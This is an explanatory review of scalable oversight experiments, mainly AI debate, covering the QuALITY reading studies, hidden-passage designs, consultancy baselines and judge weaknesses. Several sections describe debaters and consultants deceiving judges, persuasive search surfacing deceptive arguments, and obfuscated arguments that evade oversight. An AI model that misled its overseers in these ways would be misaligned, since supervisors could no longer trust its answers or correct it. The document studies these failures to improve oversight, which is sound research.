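# Telling judge failures from model failures in scalable oversight experiments

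## How oversight experiments work and where they can fail

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Developers need them because much of what a language model does cannot be scored automatically, so people rate its outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever earned high ratings. If the raters cannot tell a correct proof from a plausible wrong one, training rewards plausibility. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as giving accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time.

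Researchers test scalable oversight methods by having a judge, a person or model of modest ability, answer questions with help from more knowledgeable people or models. The researchers know the correct answers and measure how often the judge reaches them. When accuracy is lower than hoped, the cause may be the judge, the experimental design, the people or models helping the judge, or the method itself, and researchers cannot tell which from accuracy alone.

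### Debate as a way to check what one cannot check

Most of these experiments test debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. They start from what a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and can recognise when others are done well even without being able to perform them, such as a robot's backflip. It is harder to supervise answers whose flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so someone would have to criticise the criticism. In debate, two systems continue this exchange until they reach something the human can decide.

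In the debate game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In the original proposal, both debaters may defend the same answer, but most experiments assign them opposite answers, and "debate" usually means that version.

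Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of any of this alone but can follow each step. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

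"AI safety via debate" also gives a mathematical reason for hope. It replaces the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q) and returns true or false. On its own, H can answer the questions in the complexity class P. If one system supplies a piece of evidence x and H checks it, the condition for "true" becomes ∃x H(q, x), which covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent can reply with y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that for some x, H returns true whatever the reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, best play by both sides settles any problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

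In a debate about how many primes there are below some enormous number, the judge has little to do. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are below half that number. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks the false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that one number for primality. But the theorem assumes that both debaters play as well as possible and that the judge never errs on the small step at the end. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, and either assumption may be false in an experiment with real participants.

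### The parts of an experiment

An oversight experiment needs questions with known answers, someone to argue, and a judge to give a verdict. Each correct answer is usually offered with one wrong alternative. The judge may be a person or a language model (an AI judge). The experiment also needs a comparison condition, because a judge who gets 75% right after a debate might have done as well without it.

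Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, set out the usual conditions (LLMs are large language models). In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The researchers assign the wrong answer half the time; Kenton and colleagues do this by running each question twice, once for each answer. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. The unaided baseline is the same judge's accuracy without help from the stronger model. The expert ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who has everything the debaters have, or of actual experts. Names vary between papers. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call a judge without help "naive".

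In an invented example, a judge answers two-option questions about short stories she has not read. She would score 50% by guessing, but the wording of the questions helps her score 55%, which is her unaided baseline. If she can read the stories, she scores 90%, which is the ceiling. After debates she scores 75%, so debate closes 20 points of the 35-point gap between baseline and ceiling.

In ordinary consultancy, the judge is right 85% of the time when the adviser defends the correct answer and 35% of the time when he defends the wrong one, which averages to 60%. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Suppose he picks the correct answer on 90% of the questions and the judge responds to him as before. Her accuracy becomes 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35, or 80%. This is now higher than her accuracy in debate, but only because the adviser is wrong less often, and she is no better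 at catching him when he is wrong. A judge who agreed with everything he said would score 90% in open consultancy and 50% in ordinary consultancy, so the choice of comparison can decide whether a debate result looks good.

### Making the judge weak on purpose

Researchers worry about cases where no person can check an AI system's work. They cannot run a scored experiment on such cases, because nobody would have the answers to score it with. However capable models become, an experiment needs questions that somebody can answer reliably and a judge who cannot do so alone. Researchers therefore set up the experiment so that the judge is at a disadvantage, usually in one of three ways.

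Experimenters can withhold information from the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, when most AI systems were weaker than people, so it was hard to find a debater that "thinks better" than its judge but easy to set up one that "knows more". In their image game, only the debaters see a picture. They argue about what it shows and may reveal one or a few pixels. The version common with language models is the hidden-passage task, a reading-comprehension task in which only the debaters can read the text. Kenton and colleagues give both sides a tool that confirms whether a quotation occurs in the text. Some check of this kind is necessary, because argument alone can't help a judge decide who is right about something she never sees, such as a coin toss.

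Researchers can also limit the judge's time. The judge may have access to the whole text but only a few minutes to read it, too little to find the relevant passage unaided. This simulates a supervisor who could check everything but in practice never will. However, a hurried judge may fail differently from one who has plenty of time but lacks the expertise, so an experiment with a time limit also tests the effect of time pressure.

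The remaining way is to use judges who know less, such as laypeople for a question in physics, or a smaller language model to judge a larger one. These judges can see all the material but may not understand it. This is a capability gap, whereas hiding a text from the judge creates an information gap. Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should include capability gaps, because future systems will probably differ from people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what they have read. AI judges are also cheap and quick, but using them requires the further assumption that weak models make roughly the same kinds of mistakes as people.

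### People in place of the debaters

In 2019 no AI system could hold up its side of a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed studying human judges with people as the debaters. Two people would debate and a third would judge. The study then becomes ordinary social science, and it isolates the part of the problem that better models will not solve, which is whether people are good enough judges.

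Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves judgment above some level of ability and worsens it below that level. A judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief gains from debate because the honest side can show her what she missed. But if she welcomes whatever flatters her prejudices, she may end up worse off, because a skilled liar will appeal to them. Irving and Askell offered this only as an intuition, and added that the level might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

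Much of their paper concerns what makes a task informative. The experimenters must know the true answer, and the false one must be plausible, or the honest debater will win too easily. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check at least some of the facts. The full proof must be too long for one debater to write out within the limit, since otherwise the judge could decide without the back-and-forth between debaters. The liar should also not reveal the lie through hesitation or tone of voice, since an AI debater might not give those cues. Several of these requirements conflict, and Irving and Askell doubt that a single experiment can meet them all.

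One informal trial shows how easy it is to miss the cause of a wrong verdict. Two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a layperson, who picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, unaware of this, never corrected the mistake, though it would have been easy to do so. From the verdict alone, this would look like a failure of judgement. For the next debate, the experimenters let the judge ask questions throughout.

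Using people in place of AI debaters creates another problem. The experiment should test whether the winning strategy is honest, but people may be poor liars because of scruples or lack of practice. An honest debater's win over a clumsy liar is therefore weak evidence about a trained AI system. For this reason, Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that would make a method look good when it does not work. They valued negative results, which they thought might be easier to believe than positive ones. That seems to give negative results too much credit, since a sound method can also fail a test because the honest debater argues badly.

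Language models can now debate in prose, but *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), still proposes using human participants for oversight procedures that models cannot yet carry out.

### Sandwiching

Kenton and colleagues trace another design, sandwiching, to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. She had noticed that language models seemed to know things, for instance about illness, that their ordinary answers did not show, and she wanted to practise drawing out this knowledge with supervisors who knew less than the model. Sandwiching uses a model that is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than a second group, the experts. The first group, with whatever help the researchers can devise, tries to reach the judgements that the experts would give.

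In one of her examples, people who know English but hardly any French try to train a model to translate between the two, perhaps using a dictionary and the model's own explanations. People fluent in both languages then assess the result. These experts must stay out of the training procedure, because it is meant for future tasks where there will be no experts to ask.

Sandwiching gives researchers a real capability gap between the model and the less capable people overseeing it, as well as experts who can score the results. It works only where experts still surpass the model, so success does not prove that the same help would be enough on tasks where they no longer do. Many studies simplify the design. Kenton and colleagues, for example, replace the experts with a fixed answer key and the less capable people with weaker models, so their experiment tests a question about human oversight using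 only models.

### Four explanations for one bad number

Suppose debate had raised the hypothetical judge's accuracy from 55% to only 56%. Buhl and colleagues list assumptions one would have to justify before trusting a system trained by debate, and any of them could have failed here. Human input must reliably reward correct answers, training must bring the debaters close to their best strategy, and the rules must make honesty the best strategy. Even if all of these hold, an experiment can fail because of how it was set up.

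The judge may be at fault, for example because she overlooked a decisive quotation in the transcript. If such errors are random, having several judges vote will cancel many of them out, and Irving and colleagues also suggest selecting better judges or training them. Voting does not remove systematic errors, which are predictable, because the other judges make them too. Debaters trained to win would learn to exploit these errors. A judge failure is therefore a reason to continue with the method only if somebody can find or train better judges. If the method works only with judges better than any human could be, it has failed as a method for human supervisors, even if every error is the judge's.

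The set-up may be at fault because the answer key contains mistakes or the word limit cut the debate off before it reached the point at issue. In that case, the 56% result is hardly evidence for or against debate. The researchers should fix and rerun the experiment before anyone drops the method or claims that it would have worked without these faults.

If the debaters are at fault, the honest one had a winning reply available and didn't make it. This diagnosis justifies another attempt with stronger or better-trained debaters, and it implies that the judge's accuracy will rise as the debaters improve. If accuracy stays at 56% with better debaters, the diagnosis no longer holds.

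The method itself can also fail. Even when the debaters are able, the judge is careful and the questions are fair, the rules of the debate can let a dishonest debater win. For example, the debater may use an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can feasibly locate. More practice or a somewhat better judge will not fix this, so researchers have to change the rules or stop using debate for that kind of question.

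## Reading debates: no benefit with timed judges, a benefit with a hidden passage

In 2022 and 2023, researchers at New York University published three debate experiments that drew on the same reading test. Debate did not help human judges in the first two experiments, but it did in the third. This may be because the first two gave judges limited time to skim the text, while the third hid the text and had no time limit. However, so many other things changed between the experiments that the three results cannot establish this.

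### The reading test

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 6,737 four-option questions about English texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most are old stories, largely science fiction, from the online library Project Gutenberg. The rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Freelance writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full before writing questions about it.

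Two groups of people then tried the questions. One group had no time limit, and the researchers kept a question only if most people in this group agreed on the answer and found the question unambiguous. The other group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. If most of the timed group got a question wrong, it went into QuALITY-HARD, a subset with about half of the questions.

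"Hard" therefore means hard to answer by skimming, and the same question may be easy for someone who has read the story. When new readers took the test without a time limit, their majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. This agreement makes the answer key reliable enough for an oversight experiment.

### Ninety seconds with the story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers through Upwork. For each question, they kept the correct option and one wrong option that had tempted earlier readers. A writer read the whole text and argued for one of the two options in at most 500 characters, adding one to three short snippets from the text as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their option, and the bonus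 was five times as large if that option was wrong.

One question asks what showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The writer defending the correct option points to Si's surprise when a woman recognises him in a smart bar. The other writer points to a banquet where Si received a gold watch but would have preferred something more useful. Neither writer replies to the other, so the debate had only one turn.

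The judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. To qualify, they had to score above 90% on questions about five short passages. Of the 400 people who tried, 249 passed and 194 went on to judge. The researchers also included some very easy questions, about one in ten, and removed judges who kept getting them wrong.

A judge could study the question and the two options for as long as she liked. Once she started the timer, she had 90 seconds with the full text, the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took her to its place in the text. Then everything disappeared and she had 30 seconds to choose an answer. One comparison condition left out the arguments, and another left out both the arguments and the snippets. Three judges answered each question in each condition.

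Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers had picked the wrong option. In every group, judges did best with snippets but no arguments and worst with only the text. Accuracy across the groups ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with only the text, from 72.3% to 74.0% with snippets, and from 67.7% to 71.7% with snippets and arguments.

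So the null result applies to the arguments. Judges who had both the arguments and the snippets beat judges who had only the text by 1 to 5 points, depending on the group. Since picking evidence is part of what debaters do, a researcher could have used the text alone as the baseline and reported that debate helped a little. Parrish and colleagues used a stricter test, which was whether arguments help once the judge has the evidence.

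Parrish and colleagues concluded that reading time probably did not explain the result. In pilots with a separate group of judges, they had tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, partly because some judges complained that they could not read the arguments in a minute. The limit made almost no difference to accuracy, and any gain from a longer limit was clearest when judges had only the text. In the main experiment, most judges answered before the 90 seconds were up, and those who usually took longer were no more accurate. The researchers allowed, however, that even 120 seconds might be too short.

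Their timings leave more room for doubt than that. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets alone and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Two arguments of the maximum length total about 170 words, which most people would need about 40 seconds to read. Unless the arguments were far shorter than the limit, judges either skimmed them or spent less time on the text. Finishing early doesn't show that judges had enough time, either. They were paid 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so a quick guess could earn more per minute than careful reading.

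In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had chosen to ignore them, some after being misled. The two groups were about equally accurate. Parrish and colleagues had not meant judges to ignore the arguments, and suggested that the arguments misled people because nobody answered them. With only one turn, neither side could expose the flaws in the other's case, which may be the strength of debate.

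### Adding a rebuttal

The group tested this explanation a few months later in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments and add snippets of their own. To improve the judging, they hired 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, ran a pilot, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them five minutes for each judgement instead of 90 seconds. The judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and they could abstain. In the comparison condition, they had the text and snippets but no arguments.

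At first, the payments made it worthwhile to abstain only when a judge was less than 60% sure. Judges who had read the arguments and rebuttals were right on 72.2% of questions, wrong on 20.7%, and abstained on the rest. Without arguments, they were right on 74.8% and wrong on 17.5%. The researchers then raised the threshold for answering to 75%. Judges abstained much more often, and were right on 64.7% of questions with arguments and 66.7% without. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. The rebuttals seem to have had no effect, since accuracy with arguments under the first payment scheme was 72.8% before them and 72.2% after.

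Bad writing is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit. The researchers reread the arguments for four randomly chosen texts and gave them average marks above 7 out of 10, with slightly higher marks for the honest side. About 90% of the honest rebuttals responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The marks are subjective, since each rater compared an argument with the best one they could think of, but they don't suggest that honest writers were losing debates they could easily have won.

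Parrish and colleagues instead suspected a problem with the questions. Some had one true answer and one false answer, which put the dishonest writer at a clear disadvantage. Others required interpretation, such as judging a story's mood, and a reader could reasonably defend either option. The question about Si's humility looks like one of these. Debate can hardly lead a judge to the truth when the answer key records only one of two defensible readings. The researchers concluded that debate does not help with reading comprehension but might help elsewhere, perhaps on highly technical tasks.

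### Hiding the story

The next experiment, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), used the same reading test as a hidden-passage task. Software marked the debaters' quotations from the story as genuine. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates on the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and one master's student with long experience of Jewish legal reasoning.

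Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge could then comment or ask questions, and each debater replied in turn. Debaters had 750 characters per turn and could use at most 250 of them for quotation. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed only about 3.5% of the story.

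Judges had no short time limit, but taking longer lowered their scores. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. Before the penalty for extra rounds, she scored about −0.15 if she gave the correct answer 90%, −1 if 50%, and −3.3 if only 10%. Confident mistakes therefore lowered her score sharply, and the best policy was to report what she believed. The scores went on a leaderboard and did not affect her pay, which was hourly.

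The researchers compared debate with ordinary consultancy, where the adviser got twice as much space per turn as a debater. They ran both methods with humans arguing and with GPT-4 arguing, always with human judges. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called consultancy a stand-in for the usual method of training models on human ratings, where the rater also hears from only one system.

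| Who argued | Method | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right. For final verdicts in human debates, it was 11 percentage points, the lowest of the four conditions. Judges were still overconfident when they claimed at least 95% confidence in a human debate, as they were right 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because debaters who had read the stories thought some of the official answers were arguable or wrong.

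With human debaters, debate's 10-point lead over consultancy had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the method made no difference. Based on the published figures, the p-value would have risen above the 0.05 significance threshold if one or two debate verdicts had gone the other way.

The conditions also ran at different times. Human debates began in February 2023, but the researchers only developed consultancy in June, and the participants changed in between. After adjusting for differences between judges, the gap was barely significant (p = 0.0487). That adjustment can't correct for practice. Participants were already experienced at debate while they were still learning to question a consultant, which may explain some of debate's lead. Molloy later reported that a GPT-4 judge given the human transcripts also scored higher on the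 debates than on the consultancies, which suggests that practice doesn't explain the whole lead. The transcripts themselves must differ in some useful way, although the human judges' questions had helped to shape them.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the text | Full text | Full text | Quotations only |
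| Time | 90 seconds, then 30 to answer | 5 minutes per judgement | No short clock, but a penalty for each extra round |
| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 screened crowdworkers | 16 freelancers chosen for accuracy | The same people who debated |
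| Comparison | Text and snippets, or text alone | Text and snippets | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why they found a benefit where the earlier studies had not. Their debates could always go another round, so a debater had to expect that someone would challenge a lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debate. All three reasons are plausible, but they made these changes at once, so the design doesn't test any of them.

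Michael and colleagues describe the judges in both earlier studies as having 90 seconds, but judges in the two-turn study had five minutes, and the arguments still didn't help. More time wasn't enough to produce a benefit while judges could see the text, even combined with a rebuttal and better judges, though it might still matter in combination with something else. A judge who can search the text has to divide her time between searching and reading arguments, so an argument helps only if it tells her more than she would have found by searching for those few seconds. Snippets easily do this because they take her straight to a relevant paragraph. If the text is hidden, reading the arguments takes no time away from searching.

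Hiding the text also leaves any kind of help more room to improve accuracy. In 2022, judges with only the text and 90 seconds answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly. In 2023, judges' opening probabilities were usually near 50%. But the lower starting point leaves more room for improvement in consultancy as well as in debate, so it can't by itself explain why debate did better.

The most important difference is the comparison. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides, while the 2023 study tested whether two opposed debaters are better than one adviser (consultancy). The results therefore do not contradict each other. If judges get nearly everything they need from the quotations, arguments would add almost nothing to a set chosen by both sides. Debate would still beat consultancy, because a lone dishonest adviser leaves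 out the quotations that would expose him.

Some of the 2023 evidence fits this possibility. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of mistaken verdicts, allowing more than one per case. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistaken verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The study had no judges who saw only the debaters' quotations, so it can't show whether the arguments themselves helped. The pilot for the two-turn study came close to making this comparison. Its judges first answered without the text and without a time limit, some with snippets only and others with snippets and arguments. Parrish and colleagues report how long these judges took but not how often they were right.

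Kenton and colleagues later wrote that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in the two 2022 studies. That summary is fair if the baseline is text plus snippets, but a reader who compares it with the 84% from 2023 could easily assume that all three studies measured the same improvement.

The participants also differed between the studies. The 2023 judges had debated the same kind of question, got feedback after every session, and met to discuss what had gone wrong. The better half of them were right in at least 90% of human debates. Crowdworkers reading the same transcripts might have done much worse, and debate-team members might have benefited more from the 2022 arguments. None of the three studies varied only the participants.

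The choice of questions also differed, and Michael and colleagues probably understate this when they call the difference minor. They used only hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, and they dropped those that needed just a sentence or two of context. The first filter should remove many of the debatable questions that the two-turn study cited to explain its null result. It did not remove them all, since debaters rated about one answer in ten as completely arguable.

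### What the GPT-4 debates isolate

The 2023 study includes one comparison in which much less changes, because judges worked under the same rules whether people or GPT-4 were arguing. The story was hidden from the judge, software verified quotations, and the judge could ask questions and choose when to stop. With GPT-4 arguing, judges were no more accurate in debate (78%) than in consultancy (80%). So a hidden story, open-ended rounds and judge questions do not guarantee a benefit over consultancy, which also depends on the debaters.

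How much they contribute is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published accuracies puts the true effect of debate with GPT-4 between about 15 points worse than consultancy and about 10 points better, a range that barely includes the benefit seen with people. Michael and colleagues emphasise a trend in which replacing GPT-4 with humans raised accuracy by 6 points in debate and lowered it by 6 in consultancy. Neither change is significant alone. The combined 12-point swing has a standard error of about 8 by the same rough method, so it could also be due to chance.

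The transcripts give better grounds for blaming GPT-4's debating. The two GPT-4 debaters together quoted 127 characters of new text per round, out of a permitted 500, while the human pairs quoted 362. About a third of what GPT-4 quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much lower for answering the other side's points. GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers as a consultant. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer and 87% of the time when GPT-4 did. They were right only 74% of the time when GPT-4 defended the correct answer. Michael and colleagues think this weakness may be partly because OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful and honest.

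"Debater skill" therefore covers two abilities here. GPT-4 was worse than people at finding and using evidence, which probably held debate back, and worse at deceiving, which made consultancy safer than it would be with a capable liar. Both weaknesses would shrink debate's lead over consultancy, and the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in the human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Michael and colleagues expect honest debaters to leave out important evidence less often as they improve, though they note that dishonest debaters would improve as well. If they are right, debate should show an advantage with stronger models that it did not show with GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive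 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* examined this prediction using AI debaters and a hidden passage.

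## What hiding the passage tests and what it leaves out

In late 2023 and early 2024, Khan and colleagues ran hidden-passage debates between stronger models and found the advantage that Michael and colleagues had predicted, which they reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also found that debate mostly did not help on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found a similar split across nine tasks. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but the split still matters because it affects how far a test with a hidden text can stand in for supervising a system that reasons better than its supervisor.

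### Stronger debaters and a hidden story

In Khan and colleagues' debates, two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and defended opposite answers for three rounds. Each debater could write 150 words per turn and a consultant could write 300, which kept the transcripts equally long. As in the 2023 study, the researchers used only hard QuALITY questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

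The researchers used best-of-N sampling to vary the debaters' strength without training them. The model writes N versions of its next argument. A second model, without access to the story, estimates how likely a judge is to side with each version, and only the version with the highest estimate enters the debate. This selection doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo with N set to 16.

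Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, choosing those who agreed with other judges and explained their verdicts well. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The main AI judge was GPT-4-Turbo, the same model as the debaters, so its only disadvantage was that it couldn't read the story.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
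| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

The ceiling figure for people comes from QuALITY's own readers, and Khan and colleagues expect the true ceiling to be higher because they filtered the questions strictly. For the AI judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between baseline and ceiling. The unaided judges saw no quotations, so the gain over them includes any benefit from the quotations alone.

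Debate's lead over consultancy was clear when people read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could question the models (p = 0.048). Accuracy in debate was the same either way. Michael and colleagues attributed their own positive result partly to judges being able to ask questions, and these results count against that explanation.

In the 2023 study, debate between copies of GPT-4 showed no advantage. Khan and colleagues' first pilot used ordinary GPT-4 with no best-of-N sampling, but people were still right in at least 86% of the debates they read as finished transcripts, and debate beat consultancy. The prompts, questions and judges all differed from those in the 2023 study, and any of them may explain the change in results as much as stronger debaters do.

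### Does a more persuasive debater help the judge?

Debate would be dangerous if debaters who were better at winning also misled judges more often. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of best-of-N sampling and self-criticism. They gave each debater an Elo rating. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)) of their debates. The best GPT-4-Turbo debater was rated 141 and a GPT-3.5 debater was rated −60, so the GPT-4-Turbo debater should win about 76% of debates between them.

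The researchers then rated every debater twice, once for the debates in which it defended the correct answer and once for the others. Debaters did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, GPT-4-Turbo was a more accurate judge when the debating model had a higher rating.

The trend reversed with consultants, who have no opponent to expose deceptive arguments. Best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive mainly when they defended the wrong answer, so the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human ratings already argue well for the truth, and that searching for persuasive arguments finds deceptive ones they would not otherwise have used.

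The positive trend in debate is encouraging, but most of the evidence for it comes from AI judges. People judged only two weaker debaters besides the GPT-4 models. Their accuracy was lower with both and about the same for each, although the AI judges had rated one well above the other. Evidently, models and people find somewhat different things persuasive.

"Persuasive" here also covers more than rhetoric. The choice of underlying model affected a debater's rating more than anything else, and stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotations. The judge's accuracy may therefore depend more on how well the debater searches the story than on how well it argues. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the same association in a small model, Llama 3 8B, trained to win hidden-passage debates. Training raised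 the judge's accuracy by 4 points, and the debaters ended up quoting almost twice as many words. Training consultants produced no such gain, and the consultants came to quote less.

### Letting the judge see everything

Khan and colleagues also ran smaller experiments without a hidden text. In one set, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks. Debate beat the best ordinary way of prompting GPT-4 only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. In another set, Claude 2 judged debates between copies of GPT-4, a more capable model. On tasks such as MMLU, a large set of school and college exam questions, Claude 2 was no more accurate as a judge than when it answered alone.

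The researchers suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, which would make this a judge failure, but the experiments do not settle the question. Using GPT-4 as the judge removes the weak judge, but it also removes the debaters' advantage, which could easily explain the lack of benefit there. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the researchers had the impression that the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively.

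Debaters also tended to concede when they had to defend a false answer. A judge can easily pick the right side once the other gives up, so this fault in the debaters should have made debate look better than it was and cannot explain why debate failed to help.

Kenton and colleagues examined the question on a much larger scale, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Three of the tasks had a hidden passage, and Kenton and colleagues call these extractive. Five were closed tasks, which had no article and covered general knowledge, mathematics, logic and science. The last task combined text with images that the judge could also see.

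| Task type | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge answering directly | Debate against the judge answering with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Better | Better, except for Gemma 7B (no gain) | Worse |
| Closed | Better | Better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 | No article |
| Multimodal | Better | No clear difference | No article |

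Debate outperformed consultancy in every type of task, although Kenton and colleagues call the advantage on the multimodal task significant in the main text but not in an appendix. They also acknowledge that consultancy is probably easy to beat, so direct answering is the more demanding comparison.

On closed tasks, Kenton and colleagues set aside two of the four judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Of the remaining two, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037) and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). With so many comparisons in the study, one p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence of a benefit. The multimodal result is little evidence about capability gaps, because Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only model that could read images, so it had to judge its own debates.

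Kenton and colleagues offer a plausible explanation that attributes the missing benefit to the judges. Developers train models to answer questions, and the models may seldom have had to decide a debate, so some training in judging might produce the benefit. The simpler remedies that Kenton and colleagues tried did not work. Showing the judge six worked examples made no significant difference, and asking it to reason before answering either made no difference or lowered its accuracy.

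More persuasive debaters helped judges less in Kenton and colleagues' study than in Khan and colleagues' study. On extractive tasks, judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On closed tasks, neither the debaters' ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges who cannot look anything up depend more on what debaters tell them.

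### When the model chooses its side

In practice, an AI system would usually argue for its own answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater argues for its own answer and the other must argue against it. They used existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. That answer was correct on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal questions, so a judge who always accepted it would have been right equally often.

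Open consultancy had higher overall accuracy than open debate on extractive tasks. On the other tasks, its accuracy was about the same with the strongest judge and higher with the weaker ones. However, judges in open consultancy found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, judges rejected the model's wrong choices far more often, though they also rejected some correct ones.

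The model's wrong choices matter most for training, because rewarding it whenever a judge in open consultancy agreed with it would reinforce most of its existing mistakes. High overall accuracy would hide this. The model also makes these mistakes on harder-than-average questions, which may be why judges caught wrong answers less often in open consultancy than when the researchers assigned them to the consultant.

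### Why a hidden passage makes judging partly a search for evidence

A judge who has not read a story cannot tell which answer is right, but she would understand the relevant paragraph if she saw it. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without the story and 92.5% with it, so the text was nearly all it lacked. The two debaters search the story for her, each looking for passages that undermine the other side. The quotations are verified, so she does not have to trust whoever chose them. She can already read and compare passages, so she only needs the decisive sentences to appear in the transcript.

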